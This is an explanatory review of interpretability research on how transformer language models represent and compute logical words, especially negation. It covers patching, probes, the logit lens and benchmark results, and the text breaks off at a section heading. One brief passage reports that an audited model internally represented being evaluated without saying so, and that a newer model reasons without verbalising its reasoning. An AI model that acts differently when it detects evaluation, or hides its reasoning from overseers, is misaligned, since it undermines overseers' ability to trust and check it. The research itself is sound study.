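# How Language Models Represent and Express "And", "Or" and "Not": Evidence from Their Internal Circuits

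## Logical operators, transformer parts and the methods for finding circuits

A Boolean operator is a rule that turns one or more true/false values into one true/false value. The familiar operators are AND, OR and NOT. The English words for them appear often in the text given to a language model, a neural network that continues a text by predicting its next word or piece of a word. These words change which continuations are good. For example, "an animal that is not an amphibian" calls for different animals from "an animal that is an amphibian". The network therefore has to take account of these words, and mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out where and how it does so. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). When the work succeeds, it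 yields a circuit, which is a small set of model parts and the connections between them that together account for one behaviour.

Research on logical words examines whether a model represents, computes or verbalises an operator, and a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another. A model represents an operator if some internal value reliably differs when the operator is present. It computes the operator if its parts turn the inputs into the operator's result. It verbalises the operator if its output states the rule that it has represented or used. A model can have one of these abilities without having all three, and so can people. Most speakers who use "or" without trouble have never written out a truth table for it.

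### The operators and the English words

A truth table lists an operator's output for every combination of inputs. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the two-input operators look like this:

| x | y | x AND y | x OR y | x XOR y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. NOT reverses its single input, so 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1.

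Under De Morgan's laws, NOT (x AND y) always has the same value as (NOT x) OR (NOT y), and NOT (x OR y) always has the same value as (NOT x) AND (NOT y). If it is false that a museum opens on Monday or Tuesday, then it is shut on Monday and shut on Tuesday. Because the two sides of each law always agree, researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone which side a system computes and have to examine its internals. A network that handles the museum sentence correctly may compute an OR and reverse the result, or it may reverse two values and compute an AND.

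The English words match the logical operators only loosely. The encyclopedia entry *Disjunction* (2016) gives the example "Mary is patriotic or quixotic". A listener normally infers that at least one description holds, that they do not both hold, and that the speaker does not know which one does. Only the first of these follows from OR. The philosopher Paul Grice attributed the others to conversational habits: a speaker who knew that both held would have used "and". Two observations support Grice. A speaker can cancel the "not both" inference without contradiction, as in "Mary invited John or Bill or both". The inference also disappears under negation, since it would be odd to deny that Mary invited John or Bill on the grounds that she invited both.

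XOR is a poor match even for a strictly exclusive "or" once there are three items. Chaining XOR over three true inputs gives true (1 XOR 1 is 0, and 0 XOR 1 is 1), but a diner offered soup, salad or fruit does not expect all three. A language model that treats "or" as exclusive may therefore have learned ordinary usage correctly, and a test that scores this as a logical error needs a prompt that rules out the everyday reading.

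A sentence with "and" does not always break down into two separate claims. "John lies and cheats" means that John lies and John cheats, which is AND. "John and Mary met in the park last night" is about a pair and cannot be split into "John met" and "Mary met". Champollion, in *Man and Woman*, argues that "and" has its Boolean meaning in both sentences and that silent grammatical operations produce the pair. Other linguists treat the word as ambiguous. "And" can even be interchangeable with "or". "Every cat and dog is licensed" means the same as "every cat or dog is licensed", although "a cat and dog came running in" differs from "a cat or dog came running in". Whichever linguistic account is right, the word "and" in a prompt does not by itself show that the task calls for AND, because it may just join items in a list.

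"Not" often attaches to a phrase instead of a whole sentence. The phrase "an animal that is not an amphibian" has no truth value to reverse; the task is to name an animal outside that group. English also negates without the word "not", as in "unhappy", "seldom" and "nobody". *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) excludes those forms and studies explicit markers such as "not".

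### One neuron as a gate

A logic gate is a device that computes one Boolean operator. Computers build theirs from transistors, but a single artificial neuron can do the same job. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through some function. In the simplest version the output is 1 when the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 or 1, a total of x + y − 1.5 then gives AND, and x + y − 0.5 gives OR:

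| x | y | x + y − 1.5 | Output (AND) | x + y − 0.5 | Output (OR) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

NOT needs one input with a negative weight. For example, 0.5 − x is above zero when x is 0 and below zero when x is 1.

The AND neuron and the OR neuron have identical weights, so a small change in the bias turns one operator into the other. The arithmetic also demonstrates one of De Morgan's laws, that (NOT x) OR (NOT y) is equivalent to NOT (x AND y). If the OR neuron receives the reversed inputs 1 − x and 1 − y, its total becomes 1.5 − x − y. This is the AND neuron's total for x and y with the sign changed, so the OR neuron outputs 1 exactly when the AND neuron outputs 0. No single neuron of this sort can compute XOR, because no straight line separates the inputs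 that make XOR true from those that make it false.

Neurons in a language model are messier because their inputs are arbitrary numbers and their outputs are graded. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums after passing one of them through a smooth function. A researcher who calls such a neuron a "gate" is describing how its output depends on its inputs over some range of cases, and has to check that range.

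### One sentence through a transformer

Almost all the models in this literature are transformers. Zhou and colleagues use the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", for which "dog" is a good next word. Replacing "not" with "indeed" makes it "frog".

The model splits the prompt into tokens, each roughly a word long, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. It holds hundreds of numbers per position in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones.

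Each layer of the model contains an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier token positions to the current one. For each position it can read from, a head computes a weight, which determines how much to take, and a value vector, which determines what to take. It adds up the weighted value vectors, transforms the total and writes the result into the current position's stream. The embedding of "amphibian" is the same whether "not" or "indeed" comes before it, so only attention can bring information about the earlier word to that position.

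The MLP layer is made of neurons and transforms the vector at each position separately. It can therefore combine "not" with "amphibian" only after an attention head has brought information about both into one vector.

At the last position, after the final layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix called the unembedding. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

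final vector = embedding + (attention output + MLP output, added over all layers)

If the rescaling factor is held fixed, each part's contribution to a logit is a separate term in that sum. Most studies track the logit difference, here the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". A positive difference means that the model assigns "dog" a higher probability than "frog", and a difference of 1 means that "dog" is about 2.7 times as probable.

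The final scores are sums of contributions from the model's parts, but not necessarily sums of contributions from individual words. Zhou and colleagues point out that in "The Colosseum is in the country of", "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the score for "Italy" independently. "Not" cannot work this way, because it can apply to any concept and favours no particular animal. Some part of the model has to respond to "not" and "amphibian" in combination, which makes logical words a harder case for circuit research than factual recall.

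### Probes, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal vectors. To probe for negation, they collect vectors from many prompts with "not" and many with "indeed", fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups, and test it on prompts left out of the fitting. In effect, the probe is a threshold neuron with thousands of inputs.

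A successful probe shows that the information is present. A probe at the word "not" succeeds even before the first layer, which is unsurprising because the embedding already identifies the word. At "amphibian", the two prompts start from the same vector, so a successful probe there means that attention has moved information to that position. The probe doesn't show whether any later part of the model uses that information. To show that the model uses it, a researcher has to change the information and observe the output.

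Ablation switches off part of a network, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average over a set of prompts, to see what the network can no longer do. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning for an internal value. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, warns that zeroing always pushes the network outside its normal range of values. Performance may therefore collapse after zeroing because later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. Ablation can also remove several kinds of information at once. For example, the internal values for a sentence about the Colosseum encode the landmark, the fact that the text is in English and the fact that it concerns a location.

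Activation patching is more selective. It replaces an internal value in one run of the model with the value from a run on a different prompt, to see whether the output changes. The "not" and "indeed" prompts make a good pair because they share the animal, the category and the grammar. Here the "not" prompt is called clean and the "indeed" prompt corrupted. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its internal values. During a run on the other prompt, the researcher replaces the output of one attention head, for example, with the saved value and records the new logit difference. Repeating this for every head shows which heads respond to the difference between the prompts. The method does not pick out parts that matter equally in both, such as any that make the next word an animal.

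The copying can go in either direction:

- Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If the preference for "dog" breaks down, the part was necessary for it.
- Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. If the preference for "dog" comes back, the part was sufficient to restore it.

The effect of a patch can be scored as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted one, a gap of 8. Noising one head lowers the difference from +3 to −1, half the gap. Denoising the same head raises it from −5 to −4, an eighth of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

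They explain why with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". No other part of the model matters, and the corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds every part of the circuit, because corrupting the head's output, the neuron's output or either word's embedding is enough to lose "Prize". Denoising finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output alone does nothing, because the copied "Nobel" is then combined with a random word instead of "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output works because its saved value comes from a run in which the earlier steps worked. A strong denoising result late in a model may therefore mean only that earlier parts did the important computation. Noising has the opposite weakness and can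 miss parts that back each other up.

Patching results also depend on the measure used. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, partly because equal changes in a logit can produce very different changes in probability. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But the logit difference can also mislead. A corrupted run favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model and brings the two logits closer together will also move the difference towards the right answer. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

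Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the patched part, while path patching changes only what one chosen part receives from another. Path patching can therefore distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, a head affects the answer through a second head. In the other, the first head affects the answer directly, and the second head only strengthens or dampens the signal.

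Once such experiments have produced a candidate circuit, researchers can test it as a whole. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of simple rules containing "and" or "or", replaces all values outside the circuit with values from a different prompt and checks that the output barely changes. Passing this test shows that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on prompts of that type, but not that it is the smallest sufficient circuit or that the model uses it for differently worded prompts.

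### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

Patching locates a part but doesn't show what its output means. The logit lens gives a quick reading by applying the unembedding to an internal vector, as if it were the final one, and listing the words that score highest. Researchers can apply it to the whole residual stream at some layer, or to the output of a single attention layer to see which words that layer promotes or suppresses.

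The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, where information may not be in the format that the unembedding requires. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example in which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. A tuned lens, which first applies a trained correction for each layer, produces readable predictions in those earlier layers. Failing to find a concept with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent. Even when the lens produces a clear word from a vector, later layers may respond to something else in that vector.

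A sparse autoencoder tackles the problem that vectors mix many things together. It is a separately trained network that rebuilds an internal vector as a sum of directions from a long list, with only a few of them active at once:

vector ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a sparse autoencoder feature, and most of the amounts a are zero for any given vector. Sparse autoencoders were motivated by superposition, in which a model stores or computes more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. An MLP layer in a modern model can have more than 10,000 neurons, and Zhou and colleagues note that a sparse autoencoder can leave a researcher with fewer than 100 active features to inspect. But the features rebuild the vector only approximately, and the part that matters for an answer may be in what they leave out. A feature that seems to represent "not" also remains a candidate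 until someone tests it by ablating or patching it.

Work from 2026 has weakened the case for abandoning individual neurons as units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. If this holds across models, it makes more sense to ask which operator a given neuron resembles than it seemed to a few years ago.

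### Matching the evidence to the question

For the amphibian prompt, a probe that separates "not" from "indeed" at the word "amphibian" is evidence that the model represents the negation. Evidence that the model computes the negation has to concern its result. For example, researchers might find a set of parts that receive "not" and "amphibian" and raise "dog" over "frog", then show through patching experiments that the model no longer favours "dog" without them. A correct answer is not enough, because "dog" is a common word and a model could favour it for reasons unrelated to "not".

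Neither finding shows whether the model can verbalise the rule, because writing "dog" applies the rule without stating it. To test that, a researcher has to ask the model what rule it followed and compare the reply with what the model does on further cases.

Tools that translate internal vectors into sentences can make it harder to distinguish what a model represents from what it expresses. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an internal vector in words and a second copy to reconstruct the vector from the description. The description is written by a specially trained copy of the original model, so it counts as evidence about what the original model represents. In an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the method found signs that the model represented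 itself as being evaluated in cases where its output never mentioned evaluation.

The gap between what models compute and what they put into words appears to be widening. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### The word "and" and AND-like parts

The Nobel circuit contains an AND, although "Nobel Peace" contains no logical word, because the score for "Prize" rises only if the copied "Nobel" and the embedding of "Peace" are both in place. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use "AND gate" in this sense, for a part that influences the output only when all the parts feeding it are intact. The term describes how disruption spreads through a network, whatever the prompt is about.

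Showing that parts of a model combine in an AND-like way is different from showing that the model handles the word "and" or "or" correctly. A typical problem in *A Implies B* gives the rule "A or B implies C", adds that A is true and B is false, and asks for the value of C. If one attention head finds the relevant rule, another finds the relevant fact, and disrupting either head makes the answer fail, then the heads combine in an AND-like way even though the question is about "or".

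## How Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B process "not"

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog" in two ways, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression and construction. Under suppression, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers the scores of amphibians. Under construction, it first builds a vector that represents "not an amphibian", and this vector raises the scores of dogs, sparrows and other animals that fit. For "not gas", suppression only lowers the score of "gas", whereas construction produces a vector that raises the scores of "solid" and "liquid".

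Correct answers cannot show whether a model handles "not" by suppression or construction, and earlier research pointed both ways. Interpretability researchers had found attention heads that lower the score of the word they attend to, including heads that suppress a name in a well-known GPT-2 task. Zhou and colleagues interpreted neuroscience research on negation as favouring construction in people. Suppression may also have a side effect, because a model has to activate a concept to suppress it. In *Don’t Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues investigated whether telling a model not to mention a concept can make that concept more accessible.

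### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of questions by hand, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and put each one into four sentence templates. This gave 648 matched pairs of prompts, on subjects from planets to furniture. One prompt in each pair contains an explicit negation such as "not" or "cannot", and the other is its affirmative counterpart. Each pair also has two single-token answers, here "frog" for the affirmative prompt and "dog" for the negated one. The study uses three measures:

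- Positive accuracy is the share of affirmative prompts on which "frog" scores higher than "dog".
- Negative accuracy is the share of negated prompts on which "dog" scores higher than "frog".
- Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which switching from the affirmative prompt to the negated one moves the logit difference towards "dog", by any amount.

Suppose the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog" is −5 after "indeed" and −1 after "not". The model is sensitive to the negation on this pair, but it still gets the negated prompt wrong.

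The researchers tested six models with roughly seven billion parameters each: Meta's Llama-3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, Google's Gemma-2, Mistral AI's Mistral-v0.1, and OLMo-2 from the Allen Institute for AI. All were base models, trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Positive accuracy (%) | Negative accuracy (%) | Sensitivity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
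| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 |

On the negated prompts, the models' accuracy is about 50%, or chance. But sensitivity is above 95% in every model, and it would be near 50% if they were ignoring "not". The result does not depend much on the particular answer words. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with random words, 500 times per model, the average shift was always smaller than with the real answers. When they averaged over several correct and several incorrect answers instead of one of each, negative accuracy rose to between 53 and 64%, still far below positive accuracy.

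Negative accuracy compares the scores of particular words, such as "frog" and "dog", so it does not exactly measure how often a model writes something false. Even when "frog" outscores "dog", "cat" may outscore both. The models do write false continuations, such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird."

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass. A model would pass if "not" only weakened the association between "amphibian" and "frog" without favouring any alternative, or if "indeed" strengthened that association and "not" did nothing. High sensitivity therefore shows that the model represents a difference between the prompts, but not that it computes the negation. The experiments on the model's internals address that question.

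### The late attention layers that favour "frog"

If the models register "not" but still favour "frog", another part of the computation must outweigh its effect. Zhou and colleagues looked for that part by switching off attention.

The ablation limits a head so that the current position can take information only from itself and from the first token of the prompt. The first token only marks the start of the text. Attention heads tend to put their weight there when they have nothing useful to copy, a pattern called an attention sink. At the last position of these prompts, the six models already place between 64 and 80% of their attention on the first and current tokens. The ablation therefore keeps the model closer to its normal working range than setting each head's output to zero would. MLP layers continue to work as before.

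The researchers applied this ablation to all attention layers from a starting layer to the end of the model, and tried every possible starting layer. The table gives negative accuracy for the best starting layer.

| Model | Layers | Best starting layer | Full model (%) | After ablation (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 | 32 | 17 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 23 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 7.8 |
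| Qwen3 | 36 | 28 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2 | 42 | 27 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 32 | 18 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 20.7 |
| OLMo-2 | 32 | 21 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 14.7 |

The best starting layer is always in the second half of the model. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention there contains a shortcut that promotes words commonly associated with "amphibian", whether or not "not" comes before it. Positive accuracy is already close to its normal level at the best starting layer, so the ablation does not simply improve accuracy on negated prompts by reducing it on affirmative ones.

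These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same 648 pairs they report results on. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and measuring the gain on the other half would give a fairer figure. I don't expect the choice of layer to account for 17 or 20 points, but the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are more open to doubt.

The models still get about a third of the negated prompts wrong after the ablation, so they do not process NOT reliably even without the shortcut. Zhou and colleagues refer to "shortcut attention heads", but their ablation switches off whole attention layers, so it does not identify which heads are responsible.

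They tested OLMo-2 at checkpoints saved during training to find out when the bias arises. Negative accuracy fell sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. A guessing model would have stayed near 50%, so the fall suggests a systematic preference for the un-negated answer. OLMo-2 was already sensitive to negation early in training. A plausible explanation is that a model learns which words occur together before it learns to let "not" override the association. The checkpoint test measured only behaviour, so the link between the early fall and the finished model's late attention layers is an inference.

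### From "not" to "dog" in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues traced the correct computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, most fully in Llama. It starts at the negated word. They collected the residual stream at the last token of the negated phrase ("amphibian", for example) and found a single direction that separates negated from affirmative prompts. By layer 4, this direction separated held-out prompts almost perfectly, so early attention must have brought information about the preceding words to this position.

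At this stage the vector could be little more than the sum of the vectors for "not" and "amphibian". The model still has to compute their combined meaning and move it to the last position.

The researchers used two interventions to find the layers that produce this result. In a form of path patching, they replaced the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers at the last position of the negated prompt with those from the affirmative prompt, then counted how often the model's preference flipped. They also repeated the attention-sink ablation, this time on a small window of layers. Both interventions indicated that attention around layer 14 is necessary, since accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply without it. Ablating attention around layer 17 raised accuracy, which fits the shortcut account, and ablating much later layers made little difference. Mistral showed a similar pattern.

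To see what layer 14 contributes, Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to attention outputs at the last position. The words with the highest scores often described the complement of the negated concept:

| Negated phrase | Word promoted by attention |
| --- | --- |
| not gas | solid |
| not in Asia | America |
| not located near the ocean | inland |

Zhou and colleagues then used another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to search the ten most promoted words at each of layers 10 to 18. In more than 80% of the examples, the search found a word related to the meaning of the negated phrase in at least one layer. A search of the most demoted words found the concept being negated in more than 30% of the examples. When the phrase excluded Europe, for instance, attention lowered the scores of "Europeans" and "europe". Both counts peaked at layer 14, the same layer identified by the interventions.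 They conclude that Llama uses both construction and suppression, but relies more on construction.

The last step takes place in MLP layers, roughly layers 17 to 25. The researchers scored each component by how far its output pointed towards the correct answer and away from the un-negated one, and compared that score between runs with and without working negation. MLP layers scored highly. The researchers then split the outputs of these layers into features with sparse autoencoders, and used the logit lens to see which tokens each feature promoted. For a prompt about materials that are not gases at room temperature, attention promoted "solid", and a feature in layer 22 promoted "metal", "silver" and "metallic". For a prompt about operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe".

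### How far the evidence supports construction

Two different interventions provide strong evidence that attention around layer 14 matters. The evidence about what that attention carries is weaker, since it rests on reading words off a vector. The 80% figure requires only one suitable word among ninety candidates, ten from each of nine layers. The annotation prompt for gpt-oss-120b included an instruction to leave out speculative connections, but its worked example counted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. Running the same search on the affirmative prompts would show how often such words turn up by chance.

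The comparison between 80% and 30% also favors construction, because far more words are compatible with "not gas" than with "gas", which gives an annotator more chances to find evidence of construction. Both figures count examples in which a readable word appears, but they don't measure how much construction or suppression changes the answer. Suppression could matter more than construction if it is rarer but has a much stronger effect.

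It is also unclear where the model builds the negated concept. An attention head can change where it reads from, but it applies only a linear transformation to the content it copies. If the vector at "gas" were still a sum of "not" and "gas", a head copying it would also output a sum. The model therefore probably combines the two before layer 14, perhaps in the MLP layers at the position of the negated word. Zhou and colleagues did not test this by ablating those layers.

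The evidence for the final step is thin. Roughly 50 sparse autoencoder features were inspected for each of about 20 prompts, yielding 13 interpretable promoting features across 8 of the prompts. In the remaining cases, the features were uninterpretable or the relevant part of the vector lay in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Features were selected by how closely they line up with the answer, so ablating the 13 would test more directly whether Llama needs them.

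All the prompts use an explicit marker such as "not" next to the phrase it negates, so the model hardly has to work out how much of the sentence the negation covers. Identifying this scope is harder in ordinary text. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) found that models could learn to identify negation words and their scope from examples, though imperfectly. It also found that an internal vector that triggers the scope task was harder to extract than one that triggers the task of finding the negation word.

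### A rival account from Gemma 3

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) reach a different view of the alternative answer in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. They mainly tested Google's Gemma 3-12B on negated factual questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". For the main analysis, they selected cases where the model gave a suitable alternative, such as "Paris".

Negation takes a similar route in both studies. In Gemma, information passes from "not" to the words that set the type of answer ("the capital of") in early layers, and from there to the last position in the middle layers. The direct path from "not" to the last position has almost no effect. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, also finds that negation first combines with the relation in the question, and that no late mechanism simply flips the answer.

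Yoon and colleagues find that both attention and MLP neurons behave differently once negation reaches the last position. Some heads attend less to "Spain" and so retrieve less of "Madrid", while others attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general. A small set of neurons then promotes particular cities, which tend to be the same even when the original answer differs. On this account, the model falls back on "Paris" as a default rather than working out an alternative by excluding "Madrid".

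If models answer negated questions with a default, they should make more mistakes when the default is the answer to avoid, as "Paris" would be for "What is not the capital of France?". Yoon and colleagues identified each model's most frequent answer to negated questions of a given type. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the models changed their answers less often when that default was also the answer to the original question.

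Suppression also looks stronger in Mistral than in Llama. When the researchers doubled the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability by a factor of nearly 4,000. The probability of the alternative also fell, by a factor of about 3, so the neurons changed the model's preference mainly by suppressing the original answer.

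The two accounts may each be right about their own prompts. "Not a gas" leaves two familiar states of matter, so the model has a definite concept to construct. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world, so the model may fall back on a default answer. Varying the negated word within one category would help to distinguish the accounts. If Llama promotes "solid" for "not gas" but "gas" for "not solid", it is computing something from the negated word, whereas a default would stay the same. The studies do agree on where in the model this processing happens. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average effect of negation from the last position in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the result moved furthest towards the un-negated answer at layer 13.

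The two studies also explain failures differently. Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a competing shortcut, while Yoon and colleagues find that the correction is weaker when the model fails. In one Gemma head, attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the correction by removing the selected heads' contribution from those words and doubling the neurons' changes. This helped, but Gemma still repeated the original answer in 58% of the cases it had previously got wrong, so a weak correction in these heads and neurons cannot be the whole explanation. A competing shortcut could account for some of the remaining failures.

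### Negation in the models of 2026

People have long complained that language models struggle with negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested models of the GPT-3 generation on a range of negation benchmarks, and Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t* described the problem in its subtitle as unlikely to go away soon. In *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, Kim, Koo and Lim later studied what they call negation blindness, in which a model gives the same reply to a question and its negation.

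The problem persists in models released in 2026, at least for short direct questions. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on negated versions of questions that each model had answered correctly, and the models repeated the original answer in 37 to 71% of cases. The rate was 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Size seems to help, as the rate fell from 61% in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter version.

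These figures call for caution because people rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a model that replies "Madrid" may be treating "not" as a mistake. The researchers screened the questions for grammar and clear meaning, but deliberately did not screen them for naturalness. They do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

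*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models give consistent answers to logically equivalent versions of a question. Without written-out reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was consistent on 50% of the nested-negation problems and 86% of the propositional-logic problems. With it, the model did better on nested negation but much worse on quantifiers ("all", "some").

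Models' accuracy also depends on how a question expresses negation. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", and found accuracy gaps of up to 64 percentage points between questions that mean the same thing but express negation differently. For example, "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it not correct that…?" are logically equivalent, but English speakers often use the second to invite a "yes". Some of the errors may therefore come from conversational habits that the models have learned correctly.

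Models' ethical judgements are similarly unstable. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), after adjustment for the reversed wording, open-source models endorsed an action 29% of the time when the prompt said someone "should" do it and 80% of the time when it said "should NOT". The rate rose from 25% to 40% for commercial American models and fell slightly, from 31% to 27%, for Chinese ones. Ignoring "not" is one possible cause, and *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) distinguishes models that do this from models that tend to agree with any statement they receive.

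*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) argues that such errors are unavoidable in a standard language model. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, but a language model spreads its probability over all possible strings, so the two sentences receive less than 1 between them. The paper proposes treating "not" as a separate operation that turns a probability p into 1 − p. Its argument shows that the probability a model gives a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true. But the argument applies equally to a model that answers every negated question correctly, so it cannot predict how often a model will fail.

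Ordinary training can remove many of the failures. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B to shift its preferences further under negation when it was more confident of the original answer. On five benchmarks not used in training, the model then changed its answer on 85% of negated questions, up from 47%. Its accuracy on the un-negated questions stayed about the same.

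## Negation in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-27B

GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads. It is small enough for a researcher to test every head, but the evidence on how it handles negation is mixed. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) reports a small negation circuit in the model's middle layers. *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* (Tariq, Cong and colleagues, ICLR 2026 workshop) found that the model scores close to chance on synthetic logic problems. *From Indirect Object Identification to Syllogisms* (Saraipour and Zhang, 2025) found that it can answer "false" when its prompt contains only "true". The tasks are very different, which makes the results easier to reconcile.

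### The Negation Effect Score

Al Mofael and colleagues built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, using seven forms of negation such as "not", "never" and "can't". Their Negation Effect Score (NES) compares the probability of one target word t after an affirmative beginning a and after its negated counterpart n:

NES = log P(t | a) − log P(t | n)

They count a negative score as a success and a positive score as a failure. By that standard GPT-2 Small fails on most of the templates:

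| Template | Positive scores, counted as failures (%) | Mean score | Median score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes | 100.0 | 3.76 | 3.75 |
| Capital of | 100.0 | 2.04 | 1.93 |
| Colour is | 86.3 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Is a (job) | 83.7 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| Can (ability) | 60.3 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| In (container) | 55.0 | 1.88 | 0.12 |
| Has (object) | 50.8 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Drives (vehicle) | 24.6 | −2.26 | −3.19 |

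Whether these are failures depends on the target word. Suppose the target is "France", and its probability is 40% after "Paris is the capital of" and 5% after "Paris is not the capital of". The model has responded correctly to "not", but the score is log 8, or about 2.1, which counts as a failure. If the target is "Germany", and "not" raises its probability from 1% to 4%, the score is about −1.4, which counts as a success. The sign convention therefore works only for targets that suit the negated sentence.

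Al Mofael and colleagues do not list their targets, but their results look like the "France" case. The mean of 2.04 on the capital-city template implies that the target was typically about 8 times as probable in the affirmative sentence, and for "likes" the factor is about 43. If the targets were ordinary affirmative completions, the two 100% failure rates are evidence of a strong and consistent reaction to negation, like the high sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues found in larger models.

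Even with well-chosen targets, the score tracks only one word, so "France" can become 8 times less probable after "not" and still be the model's first choice. Comparing two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "dog", avoids this problem.

### The heads in layers 4 to 6

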